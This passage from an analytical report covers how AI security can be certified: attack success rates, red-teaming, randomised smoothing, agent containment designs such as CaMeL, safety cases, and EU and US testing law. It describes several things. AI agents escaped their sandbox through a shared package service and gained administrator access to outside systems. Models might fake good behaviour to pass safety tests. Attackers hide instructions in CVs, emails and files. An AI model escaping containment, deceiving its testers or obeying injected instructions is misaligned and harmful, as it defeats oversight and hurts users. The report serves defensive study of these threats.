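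NIST uses the proof to argue against a "one and done" approach to AI security. In mathematics, adding an unprovable truth to the rules still leaves other truths that can't be proved. Vassilev expects guardrails to behave the same way, so developers can patch each weakness they find but never finish. He recommends that red teams, whose job is to attack the system, keep looking for new adversarial prompts and that developers update the guardrails in response. Organisations should also limit the damage from successful attacks and prepare to recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

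This is sensible advice, but experience with attacks supports it better than the theorem does. The proof does not show defenders which rules to add, and Vassilev says only that updating them with newly discovered prompts may be effective. Certifiers who took the advice would issue certificates for shorter periods and examine how quickly the maker finds and repairs weaknesses. EUCC already lets laboratories assess a maker's patching procedure in advance.

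### Replies to the sceptics

Vassilev aims to outspend attackers, and so concedes that security against a limited attacker is worth having. A certificate can cover exactly that kind of security. Herley's example is random passwords longer than 40 characters, which are safe from guessing if attackers can make only a limited number of guesses. This conclusion depends on an assumption about what attackers can't do, but if the assumption is wrong, a successful attack will reveal it.

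Failed attacks are evidence of security, though not proof. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious flaw within the attacker's reach. A team then spends a month looking for one and finds nothing. The certifier should lower that estimate more if the team is skilled than if it is not.

| Chance that the team would find a flaw if there is one | Chance of a flaw after the team finds nothing |
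|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A failed attack by very good testers should change the certifier's mind, but one by weak testers is almost no evidence of security. Nobody knows what share of flaws a team would find, which is the figure in the left-hand column. A certifier could estimate it by giving the team products with known flaws, but those may be easier to find than the unknown ones. A second team that would also find 80% of flaws could reduce the 17% chance of a flaw to about 4%, but only if the two teams' failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and separate teams of testers may well miss the same difficult attacks.

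*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as theories do in science and mathematics. On this view, a successful attack on a certified product gives the certifier a reason to revise the claim or the requirements, and a claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it deserves more trust than an untested one.

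Buyers also have to decide without proof. For a company choosing between two email assistants, rejecting both has drawbacks too. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about a system, including uncertainty about the test itself, is best expressed as a probability. If the evidence falls short of a requirement, they would rather have people decide openly how much risk to accept than overstate the evidence. They also object to using the limits of testing as an excuse for certifying compliance with good practice alone, since nobody has collected much evidence of how well those practices work.

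Another option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developer believed. Plants that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. A company could treat an AI assistant the same way by assuming that some attacks will succeed and requiring an employee to approve every payment through a system the assistant can't control.

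## Certifying a system's design instead of its test results

An AI assistant that has no way of making payments can't make a fraudulent one, however an attacker words the request. A certifier who confirms that the assistant lacks this access doesn't need to know how often attacks fool the model. On this view, a security certificate should rest on what a system cannot do under any attack, and tests should mainly check that the system matches its design. Certifiers of aircraft software and encryption products already work largely this way.

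### Evidence for aircraft software and encryption products

No manufacturer could run flight software for the billions of hours that Butler and Finelli calculated, so aviation regulators ask how the manufacturer built and checked the software. The main guidance is DO-178C, completed in 2011. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, DO-178C consists of objectives for the development process, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows the objectives have been met.

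The objectives a manufacturer must meet depend on the software's level, which is set by the worst effect that a software error could have on the aircraft. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out what the manufacturer has to show at each level. Level E has no objectives. At Level D, the software requirements must correctly reflect those of the wider system, the finished program must meet them, and planning, checking and version control must be adequate. Level C adds objectives for the detailed design, and Levels B and A add independent checks.

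Testing is still a large part of certification. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and include illegal inputs and abnormal conditions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. They measure which parts of the program the tests exercised and add tests for the parts they missed. The resulting percentage measures how thorough the tests were, not how often an attack would succeed. DO-178C addresses errors rather than attacks. It also relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements, so software could meet every objective and still do the wrong thing if either is flawed.

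FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules, does deal with attackers. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, US federal agencies need validated modules for sensitive but unclassified information, and laboratories check the modules in eleven areas. NIST specifies what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. At the strictest level, the documentation states what should be true before and after each component runs.

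The standard also has a category for attacks that its other requirements don't cover. According to an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), vendors at the lower levels only have to specify their protection against attacks for which no testable requirements exist. At the top level, the requirements must be testable. The result doesn't depend on an attack success rate in either case.

These methods work because engineers can specify what the software should do. A cipher, for example, has one correct output for each combination of key and message. Nobody can write such a specification for a general-purpose language model. Code coverage also provides almost no evidence about a language model, because a single harmless prompt exercises most of the code that runs it.

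### Certified robustness

Researchers can still prove limited facts about some models, such as that no change to an input within a defined distance will alter the output. One of the most widely applicable methods is *randomised smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

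1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and count the labels.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *p*₁ on the true share of the winning label and an upper bound *p*₂ on that of the runner-up.
5. Calculate the radius within which the answer cannot change:

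*r* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, the winning label has at least 90% of the votes and the runner-up has at most 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With shares of 99% and 1%, it would be 1.16. More noise increases the radius for given shares, but it makes the image harder to recognise, which divides the votes more evenly between labels.

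The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 0.63 to one value. If the attacker alters every value in a 224 by 224 colour image equally, the same radius covers changes of about 0.0016 each, less than half the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how many votes can change. Like statistical bounds on attack tests, the guarantee depends on sampling, but here the defender draws the samples. An attacker can choose the image but not the noise, so the guarantee covers every attack method within the radius, at the stated confidence.

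On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. This means the classifier labelled 49% of the test images correctly and no change smaller than 0.5 could have altered those labels. The other 51% include images it got wrong without an attack and images for which the method couldn't rule out such a change.

### Whether certified robustness amounts to security

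In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that these guarantees do not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that a certified label is stable but may still be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image, the method may certify the wrong label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an altered image to measure the strength of the attack. Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that ignores the image and gives the same label 75% of the time. With *σ* at 0.5 and the remaining votes going to one other label, every image would get a certified radius of 0.34.

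The radius can also help an attacker, who learns where not to search. The guarantee applies only to changes measured in the chosen way. Rotating a photograph slightly can change its pixel values a lot, even though a person would see the same picture. Other attacks, such as stealing the model or planting a hidden weakness during training, don't involve a small change to an input.

Cullen and colleagues fear that buyers who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They accept that partial protection is still protection, but expect the harm from misleading presentation to outweigh the benefit. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy technology, so it is more a reasonable worry than a finding about buyers.

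A certification laboratory can answer the main objection better because it knows the correct labels of its test images. It can count only correct answers, as Cohen and colleagues did, and report a minimum accuracy under any attack within the radius. It could honestly claim that minimum for images like those tested. But 49% accuracy against tiny changes would be of little use to most buyers. Language models are harder to certify this way because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. For AI agents, it is more practical to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit the consequences.

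### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. A separate program checks each action the model requests against a written policy and blocks forbidden ones. A successful attack on the model does not break the system's security if the program blocks the resulting action.

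The simplest policies restrict permissions. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, can contain an agent that runs code. Such limits are hard to set for agents with broad jobs. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox allows an agent to send email, an attacker may still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

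CaMeL, a design published in 2025, deals with this problem by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program containing all the steps.
2. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content, and returns the information that the program needs. It cannot use tools.
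3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against a security policy. The policy might, for example, forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox. The planning model never sees that instruction, and its program has no step for forwarding the inbox, so repeating the attack makes no difference. This property, called *control-flow integrity*, means that untrusted data can't add actions to the plan. The hidden text could still distort the summary, because the second model reads it.

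### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect a user whose request gives untrusted data control over an important detail. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can change the payment without changing the agent's plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found a related weakness in agents that operate graphical interfaces. These agents' plans need many branches for whatever might appear on the screen, and misleading content can steer an agent down a harmful one.

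The interpreter must also work correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) identified cases in which CaMeL's interpreter fails to track secret information. They built an alternative and checked its security theorems with the proof checker Lean. If a plan makes no exceptions to the rules, their guarantee holds even when an attacker has fully compromised the model. The guarantee still depends on the developer labeling data sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

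A system built from secure components can still be insecure. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and found that one agent could pass untrusted text to another as a trusted instruction. They proved that any such system with an untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate.

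| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These attack success rates, each measured on 949 attacked tasks, don't reliably show how the designs differ. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The design in the middle column has a known flaw, but its rates are 0.5% or less. Only the proof and the inspection of how agents communicate distinguish these systems from one with multi-CaMeL.

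Real sandboxes can have similar gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. Without an outside attacker directing them, they compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes this to a failure to check every route out of the sandbox, and says it does not show that containment is impossible. That is fair, but a certifier who had accepted the claim "these agents have no general internet access" would have been wrong, so design evidence has to cover the shared services as well as the sandbox itself.

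Certifiers can test a system's permission limits without waiting for an attack to fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a compromised-model test, covering 609 combinations of task and attack, that inserts the attacker's tool call directly and measures whether the permission system stops it. More persuasive prompts won't make the result outdated, although attackers could still find an action that the permissions should have forbidden.

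### What the limits cost

An agent that commits to a plan before seeing the data is less useful because it can't respond to surprises. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and less than one point larger with multi-CaMeL. Foerster and colleagues' design for graphical interfaces retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

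| Design | Tested in | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, against 59 for the SecureClaw design |
| CaMeL with policy checks | Garby and colleagues | None | 18 of 48, about half as many as without the checks |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | Garby and colleagues | 2 of 1,296 | About twice as many as CaMeL with policy checks |
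| Kairos, which enforces rules at the system boundary | *Kairos* (2026) | 2.7%, against 47.0% undefended | 85.1%, against 82.7% undefended |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows don't form a ranking. Within a single test, the trade-off is often clear. *AutoDojo* (2026) found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. In *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an undefended agent. CapLite's own design stopped every attack and used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. Three other designs completed 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite, but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks.

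Kairos kept almost all of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks, but attacks optimised against it succeeded 8.8% of the time. A buyer might prefer that to an assistant that can't do half its work. However, a measured reduction in risk is a weaker claim than a proof that certain actions are impossible.

The low rates in the table also need careful interpretation. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in their benchmark needed a tool that the plan for the task would never use. Those attacks lower the attack success rate without testing the system's data checks. Both successful attacks came from one of the remaining 47 combinations, in which a malicious file changed a payment. The agent had made an explicit exception that allowed it to act on the file. Forbidding such exceptions stopped the attack but made three of the 16 user tasks impossible.

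### Joining design evidence and test results

A certifier can use an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, to decide whether proofs, permission lists and attack tests together support the certificate. Holloway and Graydon describe five parts: the claims about the system, the evidence, the reasoning that connects the two, the context in which the claims apply, and the assumptions accepted without proof. When they wrote out the assurance case implied by DO-178C, they found its reasoning hard to discern, even though the required evidence was explicit.

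A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk above a set limit. A red team tries to obtain answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes to obtain. The developer then estimates how much this delay would deter misuse.

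The argument would use an attack success rate to estimate that delay. Suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed and a misuser can make 200 attempts a day. Each answer then takes about a day to get. If a harmful project needs 100 answers and would have taken ten days without safeguards, it now takes about 110. This might deter most misusers if few would spend more than two months on the project. But if someone finds a jailbreak that works for every request, nearly all the delay disappears. The 0.5% figure would then be misleading, even if the testers had measured it accurately.

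Several other claims must hold before the red team's result can support the top one:

| What must hold | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Expert judgement of capability tests |
| The test requests represent what misusers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger in practice than those in use | Comparison of the two, with expert judgement of the differences |
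| Red team members are more capable than typical novice misusers and have good reasons to succeed | Hiring criteria and large payments for success |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Arguments that deception and planted behaviour are implausible |
| The developer hasn't overestimated the delay caused by account bans | A separate red team and expert judgement |
| The risk estimate errs on the side of caution | Expert judgement |
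| The developer responds to rising risk within a month | Written procedures |
| The safeguards stay in place | Written commitments |

This makes the weak points easier to find than a single attack success rate would. Much of the case depends on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The argument about the model's behaviour rests partly on the claim that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would need new evidence for that claim for each more capable model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers in safety assurance, calls for rethinking AI safety cases with methods from established safety-critical industries.

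The one-month response time in the example also limits where the argument applies. In one simulation, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so the developer had time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem. Prompt injection is one such threat, since an agent can leak a file within seconds of reading a malicious email. A case for that agent would need evidence that its permissions block the leak when the agent attempts it, and the attack success rate would indicate how often those permissions are needed.

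## What product law asks of security testing for AI

The European Union already requires something like an assurance case for certain AI products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, a company that provides a *high-risk* AI system must identify and reduce the system's risks, test it, and keep records of the whole process. Those records can include an attack success rate. Unlike China's standard for generative AI, the Act sets no maximum rate and leaves the provider to work out what level of security is appropriate.

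A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. It is also high-risk if it provides a safety function in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Most coding agents and email assistants, the products with the most published attack success rates, are in neither group, so the Act's security requirements don't cover them. The requirements do cover a recruitment agent that reads CVs, which an applicant could attack by hiding an instruction to rank their own CV first.

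### Resilience without a pass mark

The main security requirement is in Article 15(5), which myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5* reproduces. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protections must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause model errors, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

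This list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a CV is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Jailbreaks are a less clear case, because an employee who gets the recruitment agent to ignore its rules is an authorised user and arguably not a third party.

Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider must test the system before selling it. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect.

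The provider of the recruitment agent could therefore set a limit of 1%, at 95% confidence, on the success rate of hidden instructions in CVs. To show that it meets this limit, it would need 299 independent trials with no successful attack. A competitor could set its limit at 10% and would need only 29 such trials. Both would have set a threshold in advance, so an authority that objected to the 10% limit would have to argue that it is inappropriate for hiring.

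### What goes into the file

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider must describe its test procedures and data, the metrics it used and why they suit the system, and the cybersecurity measures in place. It must also include the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Stating only that 0.5% of attacks succeeded wouldn't be enough, because the documentation must show how the provider got that figure.

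*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act already allowed small and medium-sized companies to submit the documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to *small mid-caps*, companies that have just outgrown that category. The amount of detail about attack tests on the form will depend on how the Commission designs it.

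The Omnibus also strengthened a rule for companies that build on another company's model. The provider of the recruitment agent and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Without this agreement, the provider might have only the supplier's system card, and results for coding and browsing are weak evidence about an agent that processes CVs.

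### Who checks the results

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider alone |
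| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law for that product requires |

The choice in the first row comes from the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), which also lets providers use common specifications that the Commission can adopt in place of missing standards. The row doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

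The recruitment agent is in the second row. Its provider checks its own quality management and documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body has to see the attack results before the product goes on sale, and nobody issues a certificate. A national authority can ask for the documentation later.

If a notified body is involved and isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, Annex VII requires it to run adequate tests of its own. It can get access to the test data and, when other means have failed, to the trained model. It could use these powers to try attacks the developer has never seen, which would provide far better evidence than rerunning the developer's own attacks. It needs the right staff for this, and the Omnibus introduced codes that specify which technologies each body is competent to assess. Generative AI has its own code, while agents come under "emerging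 AI technologies".

The Omnibus also clarified that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the law for the product lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The cybersecurity standard they would need is still a draft.

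### Dates, updates and monitoring after sale

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties, mainly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Security and other requirements for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
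| The same requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting Article 15. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, so the company would have a reason to delay an upgrade that might make the agent more secure. Common Criteria certificates create a similar problem when makers avoid improvements that would make them lose the certificate.

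Once a system is subject to the Act, it needs a new conformity assessment after any *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, or if it changes the system's purpose. A provider that expects to retrain its model every month would benefit from describing those updates, and the tests each must pass, in the original documentation.

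An attack success rate suits this job well. The provider could commit to rerunning a fixed set of attacks, along with some new ones, and to withholding any update whose rate exceeds the limit. As long as the provider didn't train on the fixed set, comparing versions would be informative even if the rate provided little information about unknown attacks.

Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, collecting performance data throughout each system's life to check that it still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. ETSI (2026), one of the European standards organisations, argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Its specification TS 104 008 describes a method for automated, continuing conformity assessment. This kind of assessment could have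 detected the change in Claude Opus 5's measured attack success rate between July and September, if someone had kept supplying it with new attacks.

### Testing duties for general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As with high-risk systems, the Act sets no pass mark for the testing.

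This duty applies to the model rather than the system built on it, which Article 15 covers. A developer might find that a model rarely helps anyone make a weapon, but the recruitment company would learn almost nothing from that about hidden instructions in CVs. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. But the Omnibus states that these codes don't give a presumption of conformity, so following one gives weaker legal protection than following a harmonised standard.

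A new prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is the closest the Act comes to attaching a penalty to a jailbreak result. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator falls under the ban if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. According to the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them.

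A measured success rate is direct evidence of whether an outcome is reproducible. If 30 of 100 simple rewordings got past the safeguards, the provider could hardly deny that it was. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded and the same input then failed every time it was retried, the evidence of reproducibility would be much weaker. The law doesn't set the threshold between these two cases. It also requires providers to correct misuse they observe or others report, so a low rate before release isn't a permanent defence.

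### The draft European standard

The AI Act relies on standards for the details of security testing. In May 2026, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, published a draft for comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282. It covers cybersecurity for AI systems and is meant to support Article 15(5) of the Act. A provider who follows it would describe the system and its setting, then identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks, choose protections, test them and document the results.

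Clause 11 deals with testing. Its headings include:

- events in a system's life that call for testing
- tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and exploitation of the model
- combined tests and red-teaming
- for adversarial inputs, which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the test, and what the attacker is assumed to know
- acceptance criteria

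These headings cover several choices that make published attack success rates hard to compare. For instance, stating what the attacker is assumed to know would distinguish a test where the attacker has access to the model's internals from one where the attacker sees only its answers. No heading mentions the number of tries or the judge, although both could come under test design.

The clause on acceptance criteria matters most for certification. Its text is in the part of the draft that standards bodies sell, and the public pages don't indicate whether the criteria are numerical or who sets them. According to the scope statement, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection achieves its goal. That could mean one fixed limit for all providers, or a requirement that each provider set and justify its own.

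If a technique isn't reasonably attainable for a particular system, the introduction allows the provider to use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Buyers should be told this, but it also means that a successful attack on a compliant product wouldn't show that the provider had departed from the standard.

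The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15(5) doesn't mention. But the draft's definition of an adversarial example involves a small change to an expected input, which fits image classifiers better than language models.

In Germany, the comment period on the draft standard ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, the draft's catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, listed 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date of the final standard. That would give providers of Annex III systems less than eleven months to apply it. Applying the standard can give them a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

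A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft has clauses on validation, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale, so it would govern when a provider tests and how it uses the results. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers the provider's organisation rather than any one product's resistance to attack.

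### A published baseline from ETSI

Companies that want a finished standard can already use ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It grew out of British and American government guidance and covers AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. It is not a legal substitute for prEN 18282, and the Estonian standards catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it.

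ETSI (2025) sets out thirteen principles that run from design to disposal. Under the principle on testing, developers must test every model and system they release as part of a security assessment, and companies that deploy a system must test it again before deployment. The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent testers and passing the developer's findings on to the deployer. The testing clause sets no pass mark and no minimum number of attacks.

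Another provision requires developers to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Under a literal reading, one successful attack would breach it. But the standard also accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software after every precaution, and it lets organisations weigh the cost of protections against their own tolerance for risk. Two companies with the same measured attack success rate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it is acceptable and both comply.

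ETSI planned a separate document, TS 104 216, on how to assess products against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An assessor can already check that testing took place, but has little guidance for deciding whether it was good enough.

Some of ETSI's other requirements may do more for security than the testing clause. Systems should get only the permissions they need on other systems, and developers who offer access through a programming interface must apply controls such as limits on request rates. An assessor can verify both without running an attack. If developers find threats they can't resolve, they must tell the deployers, who must tell the users.

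### Two other ways to satisfy Article 15

A provider can also use evidence from other EU cybersecurity laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. If a high-risk AI system meets them, the law treats it as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

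The shortcut applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) states in its preamble that the maker's risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The maker of the recruitment agent couldn't satisfy Article 15 by showing only that the login page is secure and the stored CVs are encrypted. The AI Act's procedures still generally determine who does the assessment.

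A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme such as EUCC can serve the same purpose, again only for the requirements it covers. If the maker left the model's behaviour out of the evaluation, the certificate would count only towards the parts of Article 15 that concern ordinary software.

### Is a success rate above zero a known vulnerability?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. If a maker's own tests show that 0.5% of prompt injection attempts succeed, the maker knows of a susceptibility that its testers have exploited.

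The strictest reading of the requirement would make it illegal to sell the product, or almost any AI agent that reads outside content. Even against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this reading, and the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", which gives makers some room for judgement. But the opposite reading, that susceptibility to prompt injection is just a property of language models and never a vulnerability, would exempt these products' most serious weakness from the requirement.

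It makes more sense to look at the individual attacks behind the rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 attempts succeeded. One email design succeeded in 40 of 50 tries, and ten other attacks succeeded once each. The tester then repeats each of those ten attacks 200 times against the finished product, with its safeguards running. Nine never work again, and one works four times.

| Attack | Result | Known exploitable vulnerability? |
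|---|---|---|
| The repeated email design | 40 successes in 50 tries | Yes, on any reasonable reading |
| One of the ten others | 4 successes in 200 repeats | Probably, since an attacker who sent it 100 times would have about an 87% chance of success |
| The remaining nine | None in 200 repeats each | Doubtful, although each could still work up to about 1.5% of the time |

The overall rate of 0.5% would have been the same if all 50 successes had been flukes, so assessors need the test log to answer the legal question. What counts as "practical operating conditions" should also depend on the attacker's opportunities. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time is a serious problem for an assistant that reads email from strangers, but may not be for an internal tool that locks an account after two suspicious requests. Assessors could judge this consistently by using attack potential, the Common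 Criteria's measure of the effort an attack takes.

Blocking the two attacks that work would remove the known vulnerabilities, but the system would still be susceptible, and a new wording might succeed. The word "known" also gives makers a reason to test less, because they won't know of attacks they never look for. The Act partly counters this by requiring regular security tests, though it doesn't specify how hard the testers must try.

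A stricter duty already applies after sale. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report *actively exploited* vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission, so successful attacks in the maker's own laboratory don't trigger the duty, however high the success rate.

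### How American medical-device rules differ

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks to see the test results before a device goes on sale. A 2022 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-capable devices with software to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, a list of software components, and evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends what to send. It includes penetration-test reports that cover:

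- the testers' independence and technical expertise
- the scope of the test
- how long it lasted
- the methods used
- the results, findings and observations

This evidence is much closer to a Common Criteria evaluation than to a success rate. A reviewer can judge how hard a device was to break from a report that two outside experts spent six weeks attacking it with full access to its design, but not from a statement that 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The maker must also explain any finding it decides not to fix, so even a single working attack gets individual attention instead of being averaged with the failed attempts.

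The guidance also treats probabilities differently from Article 9 of the AI Act. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or models, and recommends assessing how exploitable each vulnerability is instead. This is sound when attackers choose when and how to attack. It may go too far for AI, where testers can measure the chance that a given attack works on a given try.

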